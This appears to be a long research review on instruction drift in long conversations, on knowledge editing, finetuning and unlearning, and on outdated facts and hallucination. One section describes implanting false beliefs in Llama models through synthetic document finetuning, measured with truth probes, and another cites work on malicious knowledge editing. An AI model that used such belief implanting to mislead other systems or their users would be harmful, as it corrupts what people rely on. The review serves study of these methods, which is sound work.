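A system prompt stays at the start of the context while the conversation grows. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots talk to each other under assigned instructions. Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers linked this partly to attention decay, in which the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as more text follows it.

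Newer models still follow instructions less well as a conversation goes on, though the size of the decline varies widely. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which the user set rules for the style or format of replies, such as avoiding pronouns. When the user set a single rule in the first turn, average accuracy in following it across 11 models fell by 26% between the first and last turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. When the user added more rules during the conversation, the average drop was 63%.

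In the study, replacing a rule restored accuracy to about its first-turn level, but accuracy then fell faster than before. A correction that a developer inserts during a conversation might also work well at first and then weaken. The analogy is loose because the study deliberately left out rules about content.

A model can also break an instruction it still remembers. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with firm limits, then asked over several turns for something more novel or ambitious. The system prompt told the models to keep track of the limits. They could restate the brief with about 97% accuracy, yet their proposals often broke it. As judged by Claude Opus 4.6, the share of runs in which a model restated the limits correctly but broke them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

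Those percentages depend heavily on the marker. When GPT-5.4 did the marking, its own rate rose to 42.1%. Most of the failures that Opus found stretched a limit rather than plainly breaking it. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The number of turns mattered less than what the user asked for. On a four-point scale, average adherence was 3.77 after a single turn, 3.66 when the user only wrote "Continue", and 3.45 under pressure, though the marking arrangements were slightly different for the 3.66 figure.

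Other experiments found that drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the word probabilities of three open models departed from those of GPT-4.1 as they played customers with assigned goals. They described the change from one turn to the next as

*D*(next turn) − *D*(this turn) = *a* + *b* × *D*(this turn)

where *D* is the amount of drift. If *b* is negative, and not so large that *D* overshoots, drift settles around −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-8B this level was 20.4, and reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6. However, random variation around a fixed average also produces a negative *b*, so the fit doesn't prove that anything pulls the model back. The conversations were also short, at around ten turns. Reminders don't always help, either. In Kruthof's experiment, having models revisit the brief twice left average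 adherence almost unchanged.

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, ran a much longer test. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts or rules to remember, followed by up to 200 turns of distracting text. The models retained the key information far better than the researchers had expected. But the researchers often asked for a summary of the session so far, and each summary could repeat the facts and so help the models retain them.

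Some models improve early in a conversation. *PASK* (2026) tested assistants that offer help unprompted. Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns 9 to 12. The score of the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite fell from 56.2 to 48.7 over a conversation of up to 60 turns.

Most of these experiments tested rules, goals or invented details, which conflict little with stored facts. Fu and colleagues tested such conflicts directly by placing a passage that contradicted a model's stored answer inside increasing amounts of irrelevant text. As the text grew longer, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave the stored answer more often. Llama did up to 10 percentage points worse with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones. Both models are small and old, and the irrelevant text was not a conversation. Still, the result suggests that a correction that works in the first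 reply needs testing again after a long exchange, with the same question and system prompt.

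## Whether editing or retraining removes what a prompt cannot

If a correction fades over a long conversation, or doesn't change the conclusions that depend on it, a developer with access to the model's weights can change the weights instead. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared a system prompt with knowledge editing and with synthetic document finetuning (further training on documents that assume the new fact), using the same facts and mostly the same model.

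### One fact, implanted three ways

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They sorted the facts into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example of an implanted falsehood | What the model already had |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts it |
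| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |

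For the prompt, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible and kept the one that worked best. For knowledge editing, they used AlphaEdit and broke each description into single-sentence claims. For synthetic document finetuning, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact with the model they used in most experiments.

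They then measured "belief depth", or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. One implanted falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, they had the model write code for a smart oven, asked it about safety rules in bakery kitchens, and had it estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. To test robustness, they warned the model that it had learned something false, asked it to find the error in a text supporting the false fact, or had another model argue against it for four turns. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

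The prompts did well on generality. Both prompted and finetuned models used the new fact in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from it, though less when the fact was egregious. The small Qwen3 models in *Cortex* did worse at such inferences, but Llama 3.3 is much larger, and its prompts probably explained more of the background.

Models given false facts in a prompt often stopped repeating them when challenged. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment to remove protections for abortion rights. In the implanted version, the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. After a warning that it had been "finetuned on something false", the prompted model answered that voters had defeated the amendment. When the researchers attributed its earlier answer to another model and asked what was wrong with that answer, the prompted model gave the real result, with 59% voting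 against. The finetuned model gave the false result both times. In the debate, the prompted model conceded that its story had inconsistencies but never gave the real outcome.

So the real result had stayed in the weights, and the model could produce it when asked. The warning also told the model to answer according to what it "actually" believed, which is close to telling it to use its own knowledge. As in the three-regimes study, part of the collapse probably happened because the model was obeying an instruction. But Slocum and colleagues also tried a milder prompt that only asked the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering, and this substantially weakened prompted facts but hardly affected finetuned ones. A user who writes "are you sure?" might have some of the same effect.

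### What the truth probes found

The researchers trained a probe on general-knowledge questions to tell true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted facts. The probe mostly classified the implanted statement as true and the original one as false, whether the fact was implanted by prompting or by finetuning. The main exceptions were egregious facts.

In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 topics they had left alone. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested whether the probes could classify the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, regardless of how they had been implanted. The probes failed on the most plausible falsehoods implanted by finetuning, including all of those set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set before it.

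Both results have other possible explanations. The first probe may classify a prompted statement as true because the context asserts it, regardless of what the weights encode. The second may detect something other than disbelief. When the researchers analyzed one such probe, they found that it responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and partly to how ordinary a text seemed, and the generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. Neither probe measures whether "350°F" is active while a prompted model writes "450°F".

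### If the correction is true

For facts that changed before the knowledge cutoff, the study probably makes prompts look weaker than they are. The implanted facts in its main comparison were all false, and most developers would want a model to drop a false claim under scrutiny. Real corrections are usually true, so other things the model has learned may support them. Claude has probably read some pages about the closure of NEDA's helpline, for example, so thinking harder could strengthen that correction. *ClashEval* likewise found that models followed correct documents more often than incorrect ones.

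That argument fails for anything that changed after the cutoff. The weights then contain only the old fact, and the model can't tell a true update from a plausible falsehood by consulting them. The best match in the study is the grade of false events from before the cutoff, which are believable but contradict what the model read. (Its events from after the cutoff are a poor match, because nothing in training contradicted them and the unmodified model already found many of them plausible.)

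The log-probability the unmodified model assigned to the false answer predicted fairly well which facts finetuning could implant, accounting for around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. This fits the Bayesian account.

Pasting the plain description of the false world into the prompt worked less well than the best of Claude's 20 versions, so the wording of a system prompt matters a good deal. In tests of different placements, the same evidence had the weakest effect in a system prompt and the strongest in web pages that a search tool appeared to return. An old directory page therefore has an advantage over the developer's correction, besides any it gets from coming later in the context.

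Finetuning doesn't fully solve this problem. The finetuned model also adhered to the implanted fact much less when the search tool returned a detailed account contradicting it. Adding a system prompt to the finetuned model didn't reliably help, and it made the results worse for egregious facts.

Finetuning does not remove the old fact either. After training on the cake documents, Qwen3-32B mentioned in its written reasoning that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Another model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Both models still stored the old knowledge, and in Qwen it was active during the reply.

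Other work casts some doubt on how far such training generalises. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that finetuning models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of their answers to direct questions, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or loosely related questions. Those documents concern attitudes as much as facts, so the two results are compatible. Slocum and colleagues also found that the number of different kinds of document had little effect on answers to direct questions but a large effect on answers to indirect ones. A developer who trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of one correction might therefore get a model that repeats the correction when asked about it directly but seldom applies it elsewhere.

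### How knowledge editing changes a weight matrix

The best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, locate a fact in the model and then change the weights there. To locate it, researchers give the model a prompt such as "Marie Curie discovered", scramble the name, and restore the original internal states one at a time to see which bring back "radium". Meng and colleagues, who developed both methods, found that restoring the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the name had a strong effect.

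The method then treats a weight matrix *W* in such a layer as a memory. The internal state at the end of the name is the key, *k*, and the memory returns *Wk*. The editor searches for a value *v* that would make the model say something else, such as "krypton" (most test edits are false), and looks for a change *D* that satisfies

(*W* + *D*)*k* = *v*

The smallest such change is

*D* = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / |*k*|²

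This edit has the same form as the temporary patch that Dherin and colleagues use to describe how a model reads a prompt, but the editing method saves it in the weights. ROME adjusts the formula to disturb other keys less, MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that a large sample of other facts does not use.

The equation guarantees a new output for one key in one part of the network. It does not delete anything elsewhere, and the change may have little effect on the answer to a question that produces a different key.

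AlphaEdit did poorly throughout the comparison with prompting and finetuning. In the Kansas example, the edited model gave the real result when warned. The task was hard for AlphaEdit, which is built to swap one short answer for another. Slocum and colleagues report that long claims blurred the internal states that AlphaEdit uses as keys, while short ones lost the context that tied the story together. Editing several rewordings of each claim did not consistently help. A single fact, such as which organisation runs a helpline, would suit the method better.

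Even for single facts, published success rates are often too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that models had answered wrongly. The edits succeeded about 96% of the time under the field's usual tests, but when Llama-2-7B had to answer normally, the average success rate was 38.5%.

Most of the difference came from two common testing practices. The usual tests feed the model the correct words of the answer as it generates, so one mistake can't lead to another. They also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything false that follows. The average makes editing look somewhat worse than it is, because two methods, GRACE and WISE, scored 1% and 22%, often because the model gave the right answer and then added errors. The other four averaged 52%. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one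 after another, average success fell to about 10%.

### Edited facts that come back

An edit can pass a direct test and still fail when the conversation mentions the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. In its example, an edited Llama model correctly completes a sentence about who the U.S. president is, but reverts to Joe Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the sentence.

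All three editing methods in the table gave the new answer 100% of the time on Llama-3-8B when no opening text was added. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the old answer returned with each of the three kinds of opening text tested.

| Text before the question | AlphaEdit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary of the old answer | 72.5 | 55.0 | 52.8 |
| The old answer, repeated | 68.2 | 61.7 | 40.2 |
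| A question naming the old answer | 34.5 | 38.4 | 37.2 |

The researchers had filtered their test set for cases that showed the problem, so these rates don't measure how often edits fail in general. The opening text also contains the old answer, so the model could be copying it, much as the models in Ding's experiments repeated a withdrawn meeting day. Xie and colleagues traced the reversion mainly to attention heads in later layers, which would fit copying, but they argue that some of these heads encode the original knowledge themselves. Either way, ordinary questions can contain the trigger, because people who ask about an outdated fact tend to name it.

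Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, that edits leave the old fact in place. They looked for a small set of weights that many edits depend on. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, switching off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of edits not used to choose those weights. Before the weights were switched off, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7% of cases. The choice of weights contained no information about the facts in these edits, so the original answers must still have been in the model.

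The researchers also suggest that an edited layer produces an unusually strong signal and later attention heads concentrate on it, so the edited fact overrides the original. In GPT-2 XL, the unedited model gave its original answers an average probability of under 5%, while ROME gave the edited answers 87%. When the researchers blocked the shared weights before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

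Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, which is newer than ROME and MEMIT. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested it and four other editors on three models. They recovered the model's original top answer for 80% of edited facts without changing the weights, again on facts they had not used to develop the technique. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reports a way to undo chosen edits while largely preserving the others.

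These results suggest that the old information is suppressed rather than removed. Most of these edits replaced a true fact with a false one, as in the comparison with prompts, but the formula is the same when the new information is true, and there is no obvious reason why a true replacement would erase more.

### What follows from an edited fact

Editing also has trouble with the consequences of a change, and the RippleEdits benchmark tests several kinds of them. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates these kinds with a change to the sibling of the musician Prince, and *SUIT* (2025) gives results for 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. The last example in the table is an added illustration.

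| What the question requires | Example | AlphaEdit (%) | MEMIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | 100 | 13 |
| A fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 48 | 26 |
| An indirect description of the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0 | 0 |
| A logical consequence | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 21 | 19 |

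The zeros make sense because the edit responds to a key that the model forms at the end of Prince's name, and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name. A correction in the prompt is easier to use here, because the model can work out who the founder is and then look back at the correction. Prompts also did better in the earlier comparison of ripple effects.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, automatically generated questions about facts that follow from an edited fact. They found a gap of up to 24% between performance on these questions and on the edited facts themselves. Their evidence is weak because they used small GPT-2 models that did badly even on direct questions. On one dataset, GPT-2 Medium edited with ROME scored 16 out of 100 on the edited facts and 9 on the facts that follow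 from them.

Newer editing methods do somewhat better. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best earlier method on questions with two to four steps. Its method also takes account of the other edited facts in each chain of reasoning, so someone has to know in advance which facts those are. The score is also based only on whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, so the model might still say something else.

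Prompts have the same weakness to a degree. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models recalled new facts well whether the facts came from an edit or from the prompt, but scored much lower on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The gaps were largest in smaller models.

In *CRANE* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, models that write out their reasoning tended to notice when an edited fact contradicted the rest of what they knew, and to reason about the contradiction instead of accepting the edit. This is a useful safeguard against false edits, but it could also lead a model back to the outdated answer when the edit is true.

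### Whether unlearning removes anything

For unlearning, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses the same retraining standard as Yoon and colleagues. Researchers can apply this standard to invented facts because they control every document that mentions those facts. TOFU, a common test set, consists of questions about invented authors.

Several studies conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) made models forget facts about authors, then changed the models' internal states in a general way that carried no information about those authors. This brought back some of the forgotten facts, while a random change of the same kind recovered much less. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that unlearning shifts a model's focus away from the key words in a question, which would leave the answer intact.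 Xie and colleagues found that the kind of late attention heads that bring back edited facts are also involved when a supposedly unlearned fact reappears.

Knowledge that seemed lost has also returned after further training, even on harmless material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that a model retrained without the data should not gain that knowledge this way, so its return suggests that the unlearned model had kept some of it. When the further training includes the forgotten facts, their return is weaker evidence, because any model could learn them from that training. The test is then whether the unlearned model learns them faster than a model that never knew them.

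Some methods do better on these tests. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) presents JensUn++, a method whose forgotten facts stayed forgotten after ordinary further training. Its tests used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and counted a fact as known if the model revealed it under any of several forms of question, including indirect and reversed ones, which is much stricter than asking once. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower relearning on TOFU than with older methods, though the model still resisted relearning less than a fully retrained one.

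Researchers disagree partly about how thoroughly to search a model for information that an unlearning method was meant to remove. Any finding of removal is provisional, but assuming by default that every method only suppresses information would make that claim impossible to disprove. On present evidence, most unlearning methods seem to suppress information rather than remove it, though a few recent ones may go further.

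A model can also infer a deleted fact from others it retains. Suppose a developer deleted the fact that Jens Stoltenberg is Norwegian but left the fact that he led Norway's Labour Party. The model could infer his nationality in one step. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds that deleted facts can often be recovered this way, and proposes also unlearning selected supporting facts to block every way of inferring the answer. This seems a poor way to remove an outdated fact, since the supporting facts are usually still true and useful.

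### What newer training data does to an old fact

Training a model on newer text is a broader approach than any of these methods. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (2025), a survey, describes research that divides a model's knowledge into unchanging facts, which an update should keep, outdated facts, which it should remove, and new facts, which it should add. Ordinary training has no step that separates the unchanging facts from the outdated ones.

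The standard protection against catastrophic forgetting can work against the update. Developers often mix some of the original training data with the new text, which, according to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), stops the new text from freely overwriting what the model learned before. This helps preserve knowledge that is still correct, such as French grammar and the boiling point of water. But if the old data also includes two decades of pages recommending NEDA's helpline, mixing it in presumably protects that recommendation too.

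O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied what later training does to earlier facts. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They trained some models on the same statement of each fact, repeated in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples of each fact, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

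After training on the twentieth fact, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. A second experiment separated the training of a fact from the training of later facts.

| How the model learned the original fact | Still correct after ten later facts taught by repetition (%) | Still correct after ten later facts taught by varied examples (%) |
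|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

How well the model retained a fact depended almost entirely on how it learned later facts. Repetition also changed the weights more, which may partly explain this.

O'Neill and colleagues then examined facts that the models could no longer use. In 54 cases across three runs with repeated statements, a model failed every question about an earlier fact. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of that gain remained. If the original gain was 10 nats, for instance, about 7 would be left, and the sentence would still be roughly 1,000 times as likely as before the model learned the fact. Of the wrong answers in these cases, 69% contained material from a fact the model learned later.

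So a fact can disappear from a model's answers while leaving a clear trace in its weights. However, the study tracked only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the answers. Even with varied examples, the training also harmed the models' general performance, lowering scores on a small set of unrelated tasks from 81% to 62%. The later facts were about other subjects, so none of them updated an earlier fact, as news of a new office-holder would.

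With real updates, a model more often seems to keep the old fact alongside the new one, which is what a developer should want. The models that could usually give an older fact when told to answer as of an earlier date had learned who holds an office now without losing who held it before, and had linked both to at least rough dates.

It goes wrong when the training text doesn't show when it was written, as may have happened with Llama-2's outdated answer about Dynabook. Web pages often state a fact without saying when it was true, and an old page looks much the same as a new one once it is part of a training set. Adding more recent text then only changes the proportion of old to new statements, and the model can still give the old version if there is enough of it.

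Labelling old text as wrong may help less than expected. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document stating that it was false and intended to mislead a model. The models could identify the notice when asked, but training on the documents still implanted all but the egregious facts about as well as it did without the notice. The models weren't also trained on a large number of contrary documents, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training. Still, it suggests that a banner reading "this page is out of date" won't reliably stop a model from learning the page's contents.

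Training in the correction also has a drawback, since finetuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate more. Correcting the model through the prompt takes less work and is often better for immediate use. When O'Neill and colleagues put each fact in the original model's prompt, it answered 91% of questions acceptably, compared with 4% without the fact. A company can drop such a line once a newer model has learned the fact, but it can't tell from the date of the training data when that has happened, so it has to remove the line and ask the model about the fact.

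## How leftover stored facts lead to hallucinated answers

A chatbot that gives out NEDA's closed helpline as if it were still open has confidently stated something false. Researchers may or may not call this a hallucination, depending on whether they compare the answer with the world today, the training data or the context.

### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to machine translation research, where it described output unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any detail the source document didn't support, even a true one. Once models began answering questions without a source document, many researchers extended it to any fluent statement that is factually wrong.

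*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this broad sense and defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so an outdated answer counts as one. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives an example from an older dataset, which labels the claim that 19 EU member states use the euro as a hallucination and gives the correct number as 20. Nineteen was correct until Croatia adopted the euro in January 2023. Bulgaria adopted it in January 2026, so 20 is now outdated too.

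In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for a narrower definition, under which a hallucination is inconsistent with the training data or the context. In their example, a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but it matches the training data, so they call it a problem of factuality. Under their definition, an answer that any part of the training data supports is not a hallucination. Old pages about NEDA's helpline would therefore keep the old answer from counting as one, even if the training data also covered the closure.

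Their definition of hallucination also covers some true statements. If a document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the input. Adding a correction to the system prompt can therefore change whether the same reply counts as a hallucination.

| Reply about the helpline | If any false claim counts | If only conflict with training data or context counts |
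|---|---|---|
| Recommends NEDA, with no correction in the prompt | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Recommends NEDA despite a correction in the prompt | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Recommends a helpline that never existed | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Gives the true answer when the prompt contains a mistaken correction | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

Liu and colleagues try to reconcile the definitions by asking researchers to state their assumptions. A test should specify a reference (what counts as true), what the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. An answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. A developer who corrects a fact in the system prompt has in effect decided that the prompt outranks stored knowledge, so the old answer counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues also recommend a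 reference with a fixed version, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, which would have made the problem with the euro example easy to spot.

The definitions matter in practice because they call for different remedies. Bang and colleagues point out that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is uncertain, but declining doesn't give it new knowledge. A model that confidently recommends NEDA needs the new information.

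### When the old answer returns

A correction may state a new fact without answering the user's question, so a model told only that Mark Rutte now leads NATO may still say that its secretary general is Norwegian.

Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TASK Memory*, measured how often models give an old answer despite being shown an update. They gave five open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, a note containing an updated fact and asked about it in different words. They also asked each question without the note, to find the questions where the model gave the old answer. On those questions, the models still gave the old answer with the note 4.9% to 46.3% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. The highest rate came from Llama-3.1-8B on CounterFact, a dataset of invented updates. The "old" answers there are the true ones, so the rate may be lower for real corrections.

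They also tested Qwen3-8B on 600 questions that required it to combine an updated fact with other facts. It gave the old answer 27.5% of the time without notes and 6.5% of the time with them. With notes, it answered 69.0% of the questions correctly. A correction can thus greatly reduce stale answers to indirect questions but still leave many other errors.

*ReDeEP* (2024) studied what happens inside models when they answer from retrieved documents. It found that in hallucinated answers, the feed-forward layers that hold facts added more stored knowledge to the model's internal state than they did when the model knew the truthful answer. The attention heads that copy from the documents also used them less accurately. The paper proposes strengthening those heads and weakening those layers. These findings fit the competition between heads and layers seen in the experiments on capital cities.

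Zhao and colleagues' newer experiments show more directly that models can fail to use a correction they are able to read. For each note, they trained two vectors to add to the model's internal state, one to make it adopt the note and one to make it keep its own answer. They added the first when a check found that the question concerned the note's subject, and the second otherwise. Models then returned to the old answer at most 1.5% of the time in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The vectors didn't contain the new facts, since without the note, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer on only 1.7% of CounterFact questions, no better than the unmodified model. The unmodified models could therefore have used the note but often gave it too little weight.

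Outdated answers can also come from the notes themselves. When Zhao and colleagues kept both the original and revised notes, 53% of Qwen3-8B's answers about revised facts gave the old version. A developer who adds a correction to a system prompt should delete any earlier correction it replaces.

### When a new fact picks up old details

A model might name the Alliance, as instructed, but give NEDA's opening hours. The correction supplies only the name, so the model has to get the hours elsewhere. If its training data contained little about the Alliance, the hours it associates most strongly with an eating-disorder helpline may be NEDA's. The resulting combination of name and hours may never have been true, even though each came from a real source.

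This explanation is an inference. On Zhao and colleagues' multi-step questions, 24.5% of Qwen3-8B's answers were neither the new answer nor the old one. These could include answers that combine old and new facts, but also unrelated guesses and refusals.

The evidence is better for the reverse error, in which a model attaches the new fact to the wrong subject. Zhao and colleagues asked about other subjects while the note was in the context, using questions the models had answered correctly without it. On CounterFact, the models wrongly gave the note's answer 5.3% to 24.3% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the note. A chatbot would make a similar error if a user asked who runs the helpline of Beat, a British eating-disorder charity, and it named the Alliance.

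System prompts seem especially prone to this problem because their corrections are present in every conversation, including those on related subjects. Pushing a model to trust its context more can make the problem worse. When Zhao and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards the context on every question, it gave the note's answer to 43.5% of all questions about other subjects, up from 39.2%. Adding a knowledge edit, which changes the model's weights, to the note also raised the error rate on four of the five models, to as much as 49%. A developer who writes "always trust this prompt over your own knowledge" might get fewer stale answers but more misplaced corrections, though Zhao and colleagues tested steering, not this kind of instruction.

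### When a familiar name prompts a guess

A user might ask when the Alliance answers calls to NEDA's old number. The model's training data includes a lot about NEDA but perhaps nothing about this arrangement. The model should say that it doesn't know, but its familiarity with the name "NEDA" may lead it to answer anyway.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could produce this error. They examined features, which are patterns in a model's internal state that researchers can link to a meaning. A group of "can't answer" features promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a record" and is active by default when a user asks the chatbot a question. Other features suppress this group when the model recognises a name. Haiku therefore answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin,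 a name it doesn't recognise.

To test the explanation, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes expressed uncertainty.

They also found an error that arose without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. The features for a known name were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku had recognised Karpathy's name but apparently couldn't recall one of his papers. It declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher.

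Earlier work on another model is consistent with this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal state into features, and found directions that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They trained the autoencoders on the base model, but changing these directions also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. This suggests that chat training used a mechanism the base model already had. According to a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the experiments used only English.

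These circuits explain only part of the behaviour. The Anthropic researchers often needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Models also invent answers about names they can't have learned. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist, and its six core models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Asking what a concept means presupposes that it exists, which may encourage an answer even when the name is unfamiliar. The rates also ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that declined to answer more often on invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones.

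None of these experiments used an outdated fact or a correction, so applying them to the helpline is an inference, though a plausible one, because NEDA's closure of the helpline did not make its name less familiar. Researchers could test whether naming an unfamiliar organisation in a system prompt also suppresses the "can't answer" response. If it does, the correction could make a model more likely to invent details about the Alliance.

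### When a true correction looks false

A model can also treat a correction as an error, a test or fiction. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, did not accept the current date as correct.

Liu and colleagues give an example of how hard it can be to decide whether a text describes the real world or a fictional one. A passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives replies that a fictional character has no real address. The reply is true but ignores the passage. A model that mistook a news report for fiction could likewise ignore the report and answer from what it learned in training. Bang and colleagues also warn that a model may contradict its input when the input conflicts with a well-known fact.

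It is uncertain how often models reject a correction, because a stale answer alone doesn't show whether the model rejected the correction or failed to use it. Either may explain why models in *ClashEval* kept a wrong answer despite being given a correct document. Written reasoning could help distinguish the two, for example if it describes the correction as a hypothetical scenario. The reasoning models in *CRANE* questioned facts edited into their weights, which makes it more plausible that a model would also reject a correction in its prompt.

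The wording of a correction may matter. According to Zhao and colleagues, the evaluation of MemT-1.0, another memory system, handled conflicts by telling the model to use its stored notes "rather than the real facts in real world". That may work in a test, but it presents the notes as untrue. A developer correcting an outdated fact should instead say that the change really happened and give its date.

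### The case for missing knowledge

Many hallucinations occur without a leftover fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model appears to have guessed, as there is no sign of an old birthday competing with a correct one.

Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from errors. If no pattern in the data separates valid statements from errors, as with birthdays, a model that imitates the text well will also produce errors.

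Their best-known result concerns facts that appear only once. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for those people at about the same rate, and each guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its error rate should be close to 20%.

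The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

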